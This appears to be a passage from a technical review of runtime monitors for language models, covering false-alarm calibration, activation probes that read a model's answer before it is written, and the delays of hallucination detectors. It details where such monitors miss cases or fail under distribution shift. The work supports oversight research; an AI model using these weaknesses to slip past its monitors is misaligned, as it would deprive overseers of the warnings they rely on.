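| A web agent will fail its task | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

The monitor missed some cases because there was too little calibration data. For high-stakes inputs, Gao had 69 independent healthy examples, so meeting the 5% false-alarm limit meant setting the threshold at the highest score among them. The monitor then flagged only 0.7% of healthy test inputs, far below the limit. The web agent had only 23 healthy examples, and certifying even a 10% limit takes 29.

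The 0% in the third row comes from only 38 cases, two fewer than the minimum Gao had set in advance. The AUROC in that row measures how well the monitor ranks single attempts, but the budget applies to groups of ten attempts at the same case, where a single false alarm counts against the monitor. An operator whose agent runs once per task would need a different threshold and might get a different result.

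Training a probe specifically for the false-alarm rates a monitor will allow can help. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao optimised a probe only for false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% false-alarm rate it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%. A similar attempt for a 5% rate reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

### What the guarantees assume

All these calibration methods assume that future healthy responses come from the same distribution as the calibration responses. The strict versions also need the calibration responses to be independent, so ten attempts at the same task don't count as ten examples.

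A change in the mix of requests can break the guarantee by itself. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops 32% of healthy medical answers and 2% of all other healthy answers. If medical answers make up 10% of the traffic, the overall rate is 5%. If their share rises to 30%, the rate becomes 11%, although the model, monitor and threshold are the same. Even when the overall rate is 5%, medical users have 32% of their healthy answers stopped. In Gao's planted-instruction test, a text-based monitor stopped 2.7% of healthy cases overall but 14% of those involving the workplace chat service Slack, though this came from only two false alarms.

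Longer responses have a similar effect because they give the score more chances to cross the threshold. If a monitor stops 1% of healthy 120-token responses and a new model's responses are ten times as long, the monitor will stop almost 10% of the healthy ones, assuming that each block of 120 tokens is independent.

Real tests show shifts of this size in both directions. In the planted-instruction test, two monitors with a 10% budget stopped 18.7% and 20% of healthy cases. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate of 18.7% or more would have been about 0.2%. De Negri and colleagues, by contrast, calibrated probes for a 5% budget, and their simplest probes flagged only 0.3% of healthy responses to prompts from two new sources. Such a low rate is also a problem, because a threshold that is stricter than necessary delays the alarm.

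The right threshold can vary widely between problem sets, even with the same model and monitor. In *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) ran a CUSUM-style monitor on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. On one set of mathematics problems, a threshold of 11.43 gave false alarms on 4.8% of healthy solutions. On a harder set, they recalibrated the monitor and needed a threshold of 47.69 for about the same rate. They present both thresholds as empirical settings without a guarantee, because the monitor scores overlapping 64-token windows, which are not independent.

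Xie (2026), in *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should monitor deployed models for such shifts with a second layer of alarms, triggered by abrupt changes in calibration or refusal behaviour across many requests. Detecting a shift doesn't restore the guarantee. To restore it for a 5% budget with 95% confidence, the operator first has to collect and label at least 59 independent healthy responses from the new traffic.

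## How early the final answer can be read from a model's state

A monitor can raise an alarm only once its score carries a detectable sign of the model's final answer. This can happen as early as the last token of the prompt or as late as the word before the answer. Much of the difference comes from whether the model needs to write out its reasoning to find the answer.

### Before the first token

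In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B on many prompts and recorded what it eventually did with each. They then trained a linear classifier to predict that outcome from the model's activations at the last prompt token, in the 18th of its 32 layers. One of their examples is a two-option question about whether osteoclasts, a type of cell, deposit or resorb bone. The model writes two sentences of explanation and then "Answer: B", and the classifier has to predict the B before the explanation starts.

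The probe makes a prediction only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Ashok and May use conformal calibration on held-out examples to find the lowest threshold at which at least 90% of the predictions are correct. Below that threshold, the model answers as usual, and if no threshold reaches 90%, the probe never makes a prediction. The 90% applies only to the predictions made, so it isn't a false-alarm budget.

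How often the probe was confident depended heavily on the behaviour:

| What the probe predicts | Cases with a prediction | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model refuses a request (harmful and harmless requests mixed) | 83% | over 90% |
| Whether it declines to answer a question (two datasets) | 44% and 15% | over 90% |
| Whether it breaks a required JSON format (three datasets) | over 8% on two, none on the third | at least 84% |
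| Whether its answer has low confidence | about 4% | high |

The conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system built on such probes reduced jailbreaking by 91%. Jailbreaking is the use of a prompt to get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The figure covers only the harmful replies prevented, so an operator would also need to know how many harmless requests the system blocks.

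An alarm on the last prompt token counts as token 0, so its lead equals the position of the first failing token. In the medicine example, where the dangerous dose starts at token 25, the lead would be 25 tokens. This is enough for a system that needs 20, but a reply that is harmful from its first sentence would still get through. The server can prevent this by holding back the first token until the probe returns its result, which delays each response once.

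Ashok and May also trained the probes to predict whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, a task that matters for this kind of monitor. Accuracy was close to chance, even though the same activations often showed which option the model would choose. They suggest this is because a linear probe can use only information that the model contains, and a model that has confused two facts contains no record of the confusion.

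Probing the model earlier in the prompt doesn't help much either. On one dataset, probes on the first quarter of the question performed at chance, and accuracy rose sharply only near the last tokens. Predictions were slightly less accurate for prompts that led to longer outputs. Among the three Llama sizes tested, larger models were easier to predict.

A lens translates the activations at one layer and one token into a ranking of words, and it can sometimes find the answer from the model's activations on the prompt. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a question that required Gemma-3-4B to work out that a landmark is in Australia and then name the country's capital. From layer 25 of 34 onwards, the lens ranked "Canberra" first at the question mark, long before the model wrote "Australia" in its reasoning. This is a single example with a small model, but it shows that the answer to a two-step question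 can be present before the model writes any reasoning.

### Three ways to find the commitment point

Reasoning models write a long trace of intermediate text before they answer. Researchers find where in this trace the model commits to an answer by forcing it to answer early, by letting it continue several times from the same place, or by training a probe.

Scalena and colleagues used forced answering, in which they cut the reasoning trace after each sentence, added "Therefore, the final answer is", and recorded the model's answer and its probability. They placed the commitment point at the sentence with the largest rise in confidence. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, this rise was typically 4.6 times the second-largest in the same trace. Google's Gemma 4 often committed after 13–23% of the trace, while gpt-oss-20b took 43–68%, depending on the benchmark.

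These percentages leave out the earliest cases, because Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. They also dropped every trace where reasoning raised the model's confidence by less than 0.5. Their method treats the sentence with the largest rise in confidence as the commitment point, so it finds one in any trace.

They therefore tested whether the text after the commitment point still matters. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, they changed 20% of the numbers after that point, and gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of runs. When they cut the trace at the commitment point and changed 20% of the numbers before it, the model kept its answer in only 61% of runs. With half of the numbers changed, it kept its answer in 72% and 27% of runs, respectively. The later text clearly matters less, but the answer isn't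 fixed at the commitment point, since it still changed in 28% of runs when half of the later numbers were different.

*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds a later point, roughly 70–85% of the way through the trace, after which reasoning steps hardly affect the answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, this was step five of six. The two results are compatible because a model may be able to give its answer halfway through, even if that answer could still change for some time afterwards.

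Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, compared forced answering with resampling. They cut traces at every tenth of their length and let the model continue freely eight times from each cut. With Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, free continuations from the first 10% of the trace reached the right answer in 82% of cases. Forced answers from the same point were right in 34%. (A results table in the paper gives 75% instead of 82%, which still leaves a wide gap.)

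Wang and Zhu conclude that the model already has the answer but the forcing phrase keeps the model from stating it. Some of their examples support this. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … − 100, all eight free continuations gave the correct −50, while the forced answer was 50. Forced answering can therefore miss an answer or return a half-finished result.

However, the 82% is weak evidence that the model has settled on an answer. A free continuation still has 90% of the reasoning to go, and Qwen3-32B solves 82% of these problems in a normal run, so continuations from an empty trace would probably succeed about as often. The result shows that the first tenth of the reasoning hasn't reduced the model's chance of solving the problem, but the model may still have to work out the answer.

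Resampling is also too slow for a live monitor. A free continuation is usually about as long as the rest of the original response, so if both are generated at the same speed, they finish at about the same time. Forcing an answer takes only a few extra tokens, and a probe takes none.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that linear probes on a single token performed near chance at predicting the final answer from arbitrary points in a trace. The paper instead used attention probes, which take a learned weighted average of the activations of all tokens so far. Scalena and colleagues used a similar design over a window of recent sentences. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, their probe fired before the commitment point in 6% of traces. In the others, it fired after that point, with a median delay of 9% of the trace. On three other benchmarks, the share of premature alarms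 ranged from 3% to 20%.

### Easy questions settle earlier

Boppana and colleagues compared two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, with attention probes, forced answering and a text monitor. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and reported whether it indicated an answer.

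On MMLU, the probes and forced answers predicted the final answer accurately from the start of the reasoning, while the text monitor needed to read much more of the reasoning to do so. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%. In one of these traces, the model wrote that it needed to recall a historical term and then went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change.

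On GPQA, all methods started close to chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the text monitor improved at almost the same rate as the probe, so reading activations gave little extra warning. The gap between the two was larger for GPT-OSS, but still smaller than on MMLU.

Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as soon as the probe reached a given confidence and used the probe's answer. On MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original performance. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the performance. In a 1,000-token trace, the alarm would come 680 tokens before the end on MMLU and 500 tokens before the end on GPQA.

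A probe can be highly confident in an answer that the model later abandons. On a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3, the probe's confidence in the answer that would be correct in Python 2 rose to 90%. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. An alarm set at 90% would have reported the wrong final answer.

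Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found the same effect of difficulty with forced answers. After each step, they measured how widely the model spread its probability over possible answer tokens. In three smaller reasoning models, this uncertainty dropped abruptly after 30–34% of the trace on easy problems and after 52–56% on hard ones.

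Detecting the drop live is harder than finding it afterwards. Xu and colleagues applied CUSUM, which adds up evidence over time, to these uncertainty scores. On difficult mathematics and science benchmarks, stopping at the alarm saved only 11.1% of the tokens on average, although nearly half of a hard trace typically follows the drop. The threshold was strict enough to protect accuracy, so much of the potential lead was lost while evidence accumulated.

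The type of task can matter more than the model. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on seven benchmarks and measured how often the internal readout and the written text agreed on whether the model had reached its answer. They agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, but agreement ranged from 4.4% for one model on a planning task to over 90% for others on logic and knowledge questions. In 58% of the mismatches flagged by the paper's detectors, the model kept writing while its internal answer barely changed. A live monitor could not use this method directly, because the readout requires knowing the correct answer in advance.

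### Answers that appear only at the end

On some tasks, models find the answer just before writing it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested models on problems such as deciding whether a count is odd or even and whether a graph contains a cycle. The probability of the final answer stayed flat until one step before the end of the reasoning, then rose sharply. In the parity task, the rise came after the model had counted all the digits. Earlier activations contained a coarse signal, but it was generally a worse predictor of the answer than the model's response without reasoning.

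Han and colleagues found a similar pattern in their puzzles and describe this horizon as one or two steps. Their probe mostly read the next word. Halfway through the reasoning, it identified the final answer 18% of the time, which is chance, and just before the answer line it reached 57%. A weak probe is unlikely to explain the low accuracy halfway through, because when they planted an artificial answer signal in the activations, the probe found it even at a tenth of full strength. They also checked four other layers and could not reliably read the final answer in any of them.

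These puzzles are hard to solve without written reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models tested, got 18% right when it had to answer immediately, which is again about chance, and 51% when it could reason first. Its state probably contained no answer to read until it had worked through the steps. On MMLU, a large model can often answer correctly from the question alone.

An operator can run a quick test by asking the model for its answer without any reasoning. If the model does no better than chance, an early answer probe is unlikely to work, and the monitor will get at most one or two reasoning steps of warning. A 30-token step would be enough for a system that needs 20 tokens, but not for one that checks only every 50 tokens and needs 69.

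### From fractions of a trace to tokens

The lead in tokens is the share of the trace that remains multiplied by the trace's length. Wang and Zhu report both figures for several models. They count an answer as settled at the first cut from which at least six of the eight free continuations are correct, or at least seven for models with thinking mode off. The leads in the last column are approximate because they are the average length multiplied by the average remaining share.

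| Model and benchmark | Average trace | Settled after | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking, MATH-500 | 2,878 tokens | 25% | about 2,160 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking, GPQA | 6,192 tokens | 33% | about 4,150 |
| Qwen3-32B, not thinking, MATH-500 | 698 tokens | 39% | about 430 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MATH-500 | 823 tokens | 36% | about 530 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 2,351 tokens | 39% | about 1,430 |

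On hard questions, the model settles on an answer a larger percentage of the way through its trace, but these traces are so much longer that more tokens remain. These estimates are generous because free continuations can succeed before the model has settled on an answer.

The probe results from Scalena and colleagues are a better guide to how much warning a live monitor would get, because they include the probe's delay. On MATH-500, the gpt-oss-20b probe fired with a median of 35% of the trace left. Traces that went straight to the final answer averaged 306 tokens, and those in which the model first considered another answer averaged 688. Applying the 35% median to these averages gives about 107 and 241 tokens of warning.

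On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, the probe saved only 6% of the trace. But the traces were much longer, with medians from 1,573 to 5,910 tokens depending on how many other answers the model considered, so 6% is still about 94 to 355 tokens. On GPQA, where median trace lengths ranged from 671 to 1,654 tokens, a 35% saving is about 235 to 579 tokens.

All these leads are longer than the 69 tokens that the system checking only every 50 tokens needs. But they are typical values, and some responses will have much shorter leads. In some traces, the probe also fires too early, when its prediction may still change.

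### A settled answer may be right or wrong

A monitor that detects commitment can show that the model has probably finished deciding, but not whether its decision is correct. In the traces that Xu and colleagues analysed, forced answers were less than 20% accurate before the drop in uncertainty and more than 60% accurate after it. Settling is therefore a sign of a better answer, on average. If 60% of settled answers are correct, a monitor that interrupts all of them stops 60 correct answers for every 40 wrong ones.

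More reasoning doesn't necessarily correct a wrong answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) examines one question to which an open model should have answered "drive". The model answered "walk" in 194 of 210 runs, which is 95% of the runs in which it made a choice. With a budget of 4,096 tokens for thinking, the error rate was still 85–100%, depending on the prompt. Thinking helped slightly, since nine of the ten correct answers came with it switched on. When the required format had an early slot for the recommended action, the model answered wrong every time. Such a format also leaves a monitor less time, because the answer comes sooner.

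Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for a sign of commitment in agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and use tools. Their agent, built on Llama 3.1 70B, searched for documents to answer 100 questions, running ten times on each. They compared the activations from the fourth step across runs. The more similar these were, the less the runs tended to differ later in length (a correlation of −0.35).

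Similar activations did not mean the agent was right. The average similarity was 0.903 for questions the agent nearly always answered correctly and 0.932 for questions it nearly always got wrong, mostly with the same answer. The difference was not statistically significant. Linear probes also failed to predict whether a run would succeed, with AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

Even as a measure of stability, the signal has limits. It disappeared on the harder half of the questions, and overlap in the documents the runs retrieved explained most of it. It also requires several runs of the same task, so an operator who runs an agent only once cannot use it. With three partial runs, a monitor could predict which questions would produce variable behaviour with an average AUROC of 0.81. Mehta and Datta recommend checking correctness separately before acting on a stable result.

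Uncertainty in the text can be a more direct sign of failure. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict wrong answers using only the token probabilities from a single response. They compared classifiers that saw the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens with one that saw the whole trace. Their 23 test configurations combined different models with mathematics, science and programming problems.

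In 14 configurations, some early part of the trace predicted failure better than the whole. Thoria and colleagues call these committed failures: the model takes a wrong path early, and later tokens only dilute the signal. In the other nine, which they call persistent uncertainty, the whole trace was at least about as good as any early part, because signs of trouble kept accumulating. (Reasoning that never converges at all can end in a repetition loop, which needs a different monitor.)

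The distinction matters for checks that compare several responses. A model that has committed to a wrong path may give the same wrong answer each time, so agreement between the responses is misleading. A persistently uncertain model is more likely to give different answers.

The evidence for two separate kinds of failure is modest. Thoria and colleagues measured detection with PR-AUC, which is higher when a classifier finds failures without flagging correct answers. A perfect classifier scores 1, and a random one has a score equal to the failure rate. Across the committed group, the best early part of the trace scored on average only 0.013 higher than the whole trace. All 14 differences were positive, but this is not independent evidence because a configuration had to show a positive difference to enter the group.

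For a monitor, the absolute score at an early token count matters more than whether a case is classed as committed or persistently uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500 was one of the clearest committed cases, but its PR-AUC was only 0.19 after 256 tokens, compared with 0.13 for the full trace, so an operator would get a poor early warning. Llama 3.1 8B on the same problems was the clearest case of persistent uncertainty. Its PR-AUC was already about 0.76 after 128 tokens, enough for a fairly good early warning, and rose to 0.82 by the end.

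### How hidden reasoning gives a monitor more time

Many services keep the reasoning trace to themselves and show only the final answer or a summary. Tokens that the model writes after settling on an answer then delay the release without exposing the user to anything. If the reasoning ends at token R and the j-th token of the visible answer is the first failing one, an alarm at token a has a lead of

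R + j − a

Suppose the reasoning is 1,000 tokens long, a probe reads the answer at token 650, and the visible answer is wrong from its first token. The lead is 1,000 + 1 − 650 = 351 tokens. If the service displayed the answer immediately after token 650, the lead would be one token.

At 10 ms per token, 351 tokens take about 3.5 seconds, which is long enough to consult a large model hosted by another company. With a fixed delay of 1.2 seconds and about 20 ms per output token, that model could return a 100-token verdict in 3.2 seconds, leaving 0.3 seconds to stop the response. The monitor can send it the answer read from the activations, and the second model can check whether that answer is correct or safe, since probes are much better at predicting an answer than at judging it.

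On easy questions, a text monitor would get less warning than one that reads activations, because the answer shows up later in the written reasoning than in the activations. With DeepSeek-R1 on the harder GPQA questions, the text monitor would get almost as much warning.

The monitor has this extra time only while the reasoning stays hidden and has no effects outside the model. If the service streams the reasoning to the user, as DeepSeek did in the Weibo example, any harmful text in it reaches the user before the final answer does. If the model can call a tool while it reasons, the call may run long before the final answer.

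An operator who ends the reasoning as soon as the probe is confident saves computing costs but loses the warning, because the visible answer starts almost at once. With the 68% saving that Boppana and colleagues found on MMLU, a 1,000-token trace would end at token 320, and the 680 tokens of warning would be gone. The operator can still stop there and hold the answer until the second model has checked it. The user would then wait 3.2 seconds for the verdict, less than half the 6.8 seconds that the remaining reasoning would have taken.

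## How late detectors of false statements react

A probe can identify the answer a model has settled on hundreds of tokens before the answer appears, but it can't determine whether that answer is true. Hallucination detectors are designed to flag false or unsupported claims that a language model makes up. Most of them react only after the claim has begun, so researchers measure how late they react (the detection delay) rather than how early.

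### A lower limit on the delay

Itkin treats the start of a hallucination as a change point, the moment a stream of measurements begins to follow a different distribution. Engineers have long looked for these changes in factory output and sensor readings. In 1971, Gary Lorden proved a limit on how quickly any detector can react to such a change.

The limit depends on two quantities. The first, γ, is the average number of healthy tokens between false alarms. The second, D, is the evidence that an average false token provides. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of how much more probable the token's measurements are in false text than in correct text, and averages this over false tokens. When false alarms are rare, the expected delay cannot be much shorter than

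ln(γ) / D

The detector has to gather enough evidence to justify an alarm at the permitted false-alarm rate. The evidence each false token supplies, D, is about 3.5 in Itkin's measurements, so a typical false token multiplies the odds of a hallucination by e^3.5, or about 33. Allowing one false alarm per 100 tokens requires a factor of 100, which takes ln(100) / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 tokens. At one false alarm per 200 tokens, the limit rises only to 1.5.

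The change-point model suits false statements because false tokens come in runs. Itkin used RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which six language models answered questions, summarised or described data using a supplied source. Human annotators marked every passage that the source contradicted or did not support. The next token is false about 0.4% of the time after a correct token and 90.7% of the time after a false one. The average run therefore lasts 1 / (1 − 0.907), or about 11 tokens.

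### Measured delays

Itkin tested the detectors on 2,700 RAGTruth responses, 943 of which contained a hallucination. The detectors use 33 measurements per token from Itkin's *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026). These include whether the word occurs in the source, whether a separate model classifies the sentence as contradicting the source, and how improbable the word is according to TinyLlama, a small language model.

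The linear detector scores each token with a weighted sum of the measurements, and the nonlinear one uses decision trees. The third detector is a recurrent network, which carries information from one token to the next, and CUSUM adds up its scores. The table gives each detector's average delay, in tokens, for the hallucinations it caught, with the share it caught in brackets.

| Detector | One false alarm per 50 tokens | Per 100 tokens | Per 200 tokens |
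|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.7 (35%) | 30.8 (31%) | 35.9 (20%) |
| Nonlinear | 14.4 (38%) | 17.9 (40%) | 21.4 (33%) |
| Recurrent with CUSUM | 9.0 (19%) | 11.5 (24%) | 13.3 (32%) |
| Lorden's limit | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the recurrent detector is the fastest, but it misses three quarters of the hallucinations. The nonlinear detector takes 6.4 tokens longer and catches 40%. These delays cover only the hallucinations each detector catches, so Itkin also calculates an average that includes misses, counting each one as the number of tokens left in the response after the hallucination begins. This raises the average delay to between 56 and 66 tokens. For example, if a detector catches 24% of hallucinations after 11.5 tokens and misses the other 76% with 70 tokens left, the average is 0.24 × 11.5 + 0.76 × 70 ≈ 56 tokens.

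An alarm before the onset also counts as a miss. This probably explains why the recurrent detector catches more hallucinations under a stricter false-alarm budget, because it is then less likely to have fired before the false claim begins. The scoring rule also means that a real warning, such as an alarm two tokens before a false claim, counts the same as no alarm.

A monitor that fires at random can appear to catch false claims. If it has a 1% chance of firing at each token of a 125-token response whose false claim starts at token 51, it stays silent for the first 50 tokens 61% of the time, and in 53% of those cases it fires during the remaining 75. It therefore "catches" 32% of such claims, on average 32 tokens after they begin. The linear detector's figures were similar, at 31% and 30.8 tokens. The comparison is rough because onsets and lengths vary in the real data, but the linear detector's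 result is little evidence that it reacted to the false claims. The other two detectors reacted much sooner than random alarms would have.

### Most claims are complete before the alarm

If a false claim lasts 11 tokens, an alarm 11.5 tokens after it starts is too late to interrupt it. Across all 17,790 RAGTruth responses, Itkin found that false passages had a median length of 5 tokens, and only 9% had more than 20. Stopping the model after such an alarm may keep it from building on the claim, but the user has already read the claim.

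Itkin's tokens are whole words, and an English word averages about 1.3 model tokens, so a delay of 11.5 words is about 15 model tokens. If each token takes 10 ms to generate and stopping takes 200 ms, another 19 tokens follow the alarm. Including the token at the onset, the user sees 35 tokens from the start of the false claim, unless a buffer holds back the output long enough to cover the delay.

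A live monitor would probably be slower than the table suggests, because some of the 33 measurements depend on text the model has not written yet. Calculating a word's relative position requires the length of the finished response, and the contradiction scores require the whole sentence. A live monitor would have to omit these measurements or wait for the text they need.

### Why recalibration does not help

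The recurrent detector's delay is about nine times Lorden's limit. Itkin attributes most of the gap to the score, which combines 33 measurements into one number and keeps only about 0.78 of the 3.5 units of evidence per token. At 0.78 units per token, the expected delay is ln(100) / 0.78 = 5.9 tokens, or 4.5 times the limit.

The remaining factor of two is harder to explain. The standard correction for the correlation between consecutive scores predicts a delay of 126 tokens, which is far too long. That correction applies only to delays much longer than the roughly 22 tokens over which the scores remain correlated, and when this detector catches a hallucination, it usually fires too soon for the correction to apply.

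Recalibration adjusts a detector's scores so that they match observed frequencies. If it is well calibrated, 70% of the tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.7 are false. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it hardly changes how well they separate false tokens from correct ones. For scores expressed as log-odds, the evidence per token is approximately

I ≈ 2m² / σ²

Here m is half the distance between the average scores of correct and false tokens, and σ is the spread of the scores of correct tokens. If recalibration doubles every score, m and σ both double and I stays the same. The threshold that gives one false alarm per 100 tokens also doubles, so the alarm falls on the same token. Itkin also tried a more flexible recalibration that stretches some parts of the scale more than others. It raised I from 0.78 to 0.87, which shortened the predicted delay only from 5.9 to 5.3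 tokens.

Changing the training did not help either. When Itkin penalised the spread of the scores, σ fell, but m fell with it. Itkin also added new measurements for responses from Llama 2 7B by having the model answer each prompt five more times and checking whether the new answers contradicted the original. This added about 0.83 units of evidence per token, but the retrained detector was no faster. Its delay, counting misses, went from 51.3 to 52.6 tokens, a difference within the noise.

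Part of the gap may come from the way the limit is calculated. D counts every difference between correct and false text, including differences in how widely the measurements vary. The CUSUM in this test responds mainly to a shift in their average, which accounts for only 0.40 of the 3.5 units in the raw measurements. A second method estimates D at 2.8, which gives a limit of 1.6 tokens. The true limit is probably higher, because the calculation treats tokens as independent even though several measurements are running averages over neighbouring words.

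The delays come from a single collection of responses and cover only the first hallucination in each. They are fairly stable under retraining. Across five random seeds, the recurrent detector's delay averaged 12.2 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1.4.

### The first false token is the easiest to detect

*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) examined where in a false passage the signal is strongest. Snel and Oh recomputed the token probabilities of four open models on RAGTruth and measured how widely each model spread its probability over possible next tokens. This uncertainty distinguished the first false token from correct tokens with an AUROC of nearly 0.8. For later tokens in the same passage, it was only slightly better than chance.

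This is probably because a model uses the text it has already invented as context. Suppose a source doesn't name the doctor who ran a trial, but the model names one anyway. Many surnames are possible, so the model is uncertain at the first token of the surname. Once it has written "Dr. Hend", the ending "erson" is almost certain, even though the name is just as false. Itkin found a similar pattern with TinyLlama, whose average uncertainty rose from 1.18 to 1.66 at the start of a false passage.

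A monitor that relies on token probabilities therefore has only one good opportunity, at the first false token, and the signal there is weak. If the scores of correct tokens and first false tokens follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.8 means that a threshold that flags 1% of correct tokens catches only about 13% of first false tokens. Snel and Oh also found that the signal's strength varied greatly between responses.

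Activations show the same pattern. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (Gupta and Buscaldi, 2026) trained classifiers on the activations of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters. A simple probe that scores each token separately had an AUROC of 0.90 for the first token of a false passage and 0.72 for later ones. But these first tokens made up only 2.4% of all tokens. At the chosen threshold, the probe found 39% of them and raised about two wrong flags for every correct one.

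Gupta and Buscaldi's more elaborate classifiers process the text in both directions, so they cannot run while the model is still writing, and the paper does not report detection delays. Its results do suggest that a monitor can work without the generator's activations. When Gemma 2, a slightly larger model, processed SmolLM2's text, a classifier on Gemma's activations found the onsets more reliably than one on SmolLM2's own, with a PR-AUC of 0.47 compared with 0.36. An operator could use this approach with a closed model, but would have to run a second model on every token.

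### Invented names, dates and citations

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) focused on entities such as names, dates and citations, which have clear boundaries in the text. They had several models write long factual answers and used Claude Sonnet 4 with web search to check each entity. They then trained probes to flag invented entities as the model writes them.

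On Llama 3.3 70B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, and a version that also makes small changes to the model's weights had 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, had 0.71. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 10% of real entities, the two probes detected 65% and 72% of invented ones, respectively.

These results don't measure delay, because each entity receives the highest score of any of its tokens, and a flag on the last token counts as much as a flag on the first. An early flag may also be impossible. In "born in 2002", the only wrong token may be the final "02", and the probe reads that token's activations only after the model has chosen it. Without a buffer, even an immediate flag comes after the user has seen the wrong year.

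The false-alarm rate of 10% per real entity is also high for a monitor that stops the model. If the errors are independent, 88% of answers with 20 real entities would contain at least one false flag. This might be acceptable for highlighting doubtful names on the screen. Some of the errors probably come from the labels, since a human annotator agreed with Claude on only 84% of 50 entities.

Obeso and colleagues tested interruption on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. As soon as the monitor's score for any token crossed a threshold, they stopped the answer and replaced it with a statement such as "I don't know". Without the monitor, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stricter thresholds raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but thresholds strict enough to reduce hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the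 correct answers.

*Prediction of Prediction (PoP)* (Badu, 2026) measures the delay of a more recent detector, which scores how a token's activations change from layer to layer. On Llama 3 8B, the score crossed the alarm threshold within 1.2 ± 0.4 tokens of the start of an error. The detector found 68% of the false tokens in entities, and 72% of its flags were correct. Scoring adds 0.3 ms to the 24.1 ms the model takes per token, so it barely delays an interruption.

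Badu's delay is much shorter than the 11.5 tokens in Itkin's test, but the two figures are not comparable. Badu gives no false-alarm rate per correct token, and a lower threshold shortens the delay of almost any detector. The errors also differ, since Badu's example is a sentence that names Zurich as the capital of France, where one word is plainly wrong. An unsupported claim in a summary can extend over a whole clause, and its first word may not be wrong.

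Activation probes do much worse on such claims. Itkin tested linear probes on the activations of two of the models that wrote the RAGTruth responses and obtained per-token AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.57. The 33 external measurements reached 0.77 and 0.83 on the same text. One possible reason for the probes' low scores is that RAGTruth tests whether a statement agrees with a source, while Obeso and colleagues tested whether an entity is real. Obeso and colleagues also scored whole entities instead of single tokens and trained on about 25,000 responses.

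Judging a complete RAGTruth response is easier, but the verdict comes too late to interrupt the model. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.894 with a linear probe on the activations of a second model that reads the text.

### Early errors in long reasoning

In long reasoning traces, detectors miss most of the early errors, although an early alarm would leave the most time to interrupt the model. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to score each sentence of a trace in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probes caught only 31–34% of the false sentences in the first third of the trace but more than 80% in the last third. Throughout the trace, about three quarters of the sentences they flagged were false.

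Lu and colleagues suggest that early errors are rarer and leave weaker evidence, while later ones build on earlier mistakes. They therefore added a second score for whether the reasoning so far depends on an error. In their examples, this score rose quickly after a mistake but fell only after several correct sentences. A monitor using it could keep interrupting a model after the model has corrected itself.

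Scoring by sentence also delays detection until at least the end of the sentence. If an error starts at the fifth token of a 30-token sentence, the score arrives 25 tokens later. That delay may still be short enough if the service hides the reasoning.

### Signs of a false answer before it begins

Sometimes a model doesn't know the answer and is likely to be wrong however it words its response. A detector may then find signs of the error near the start. *DRIFT* (2026) describes a detector trained on questions with complete answers and tested on partial ones. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, its AUROC was only 4.9 points higher with the whole answer than with the first 5%, so most of the signal it could use was available almost immediately.

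*Detection Without Correction* (2026) tested an earlier point, before the model generated its first token. Where activation probes could detect hallucinations at all, they could do so at that point. In every model with more than 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output was a better indicator than the probes, but a monitor can measure that confidence only after the model has started generating output.

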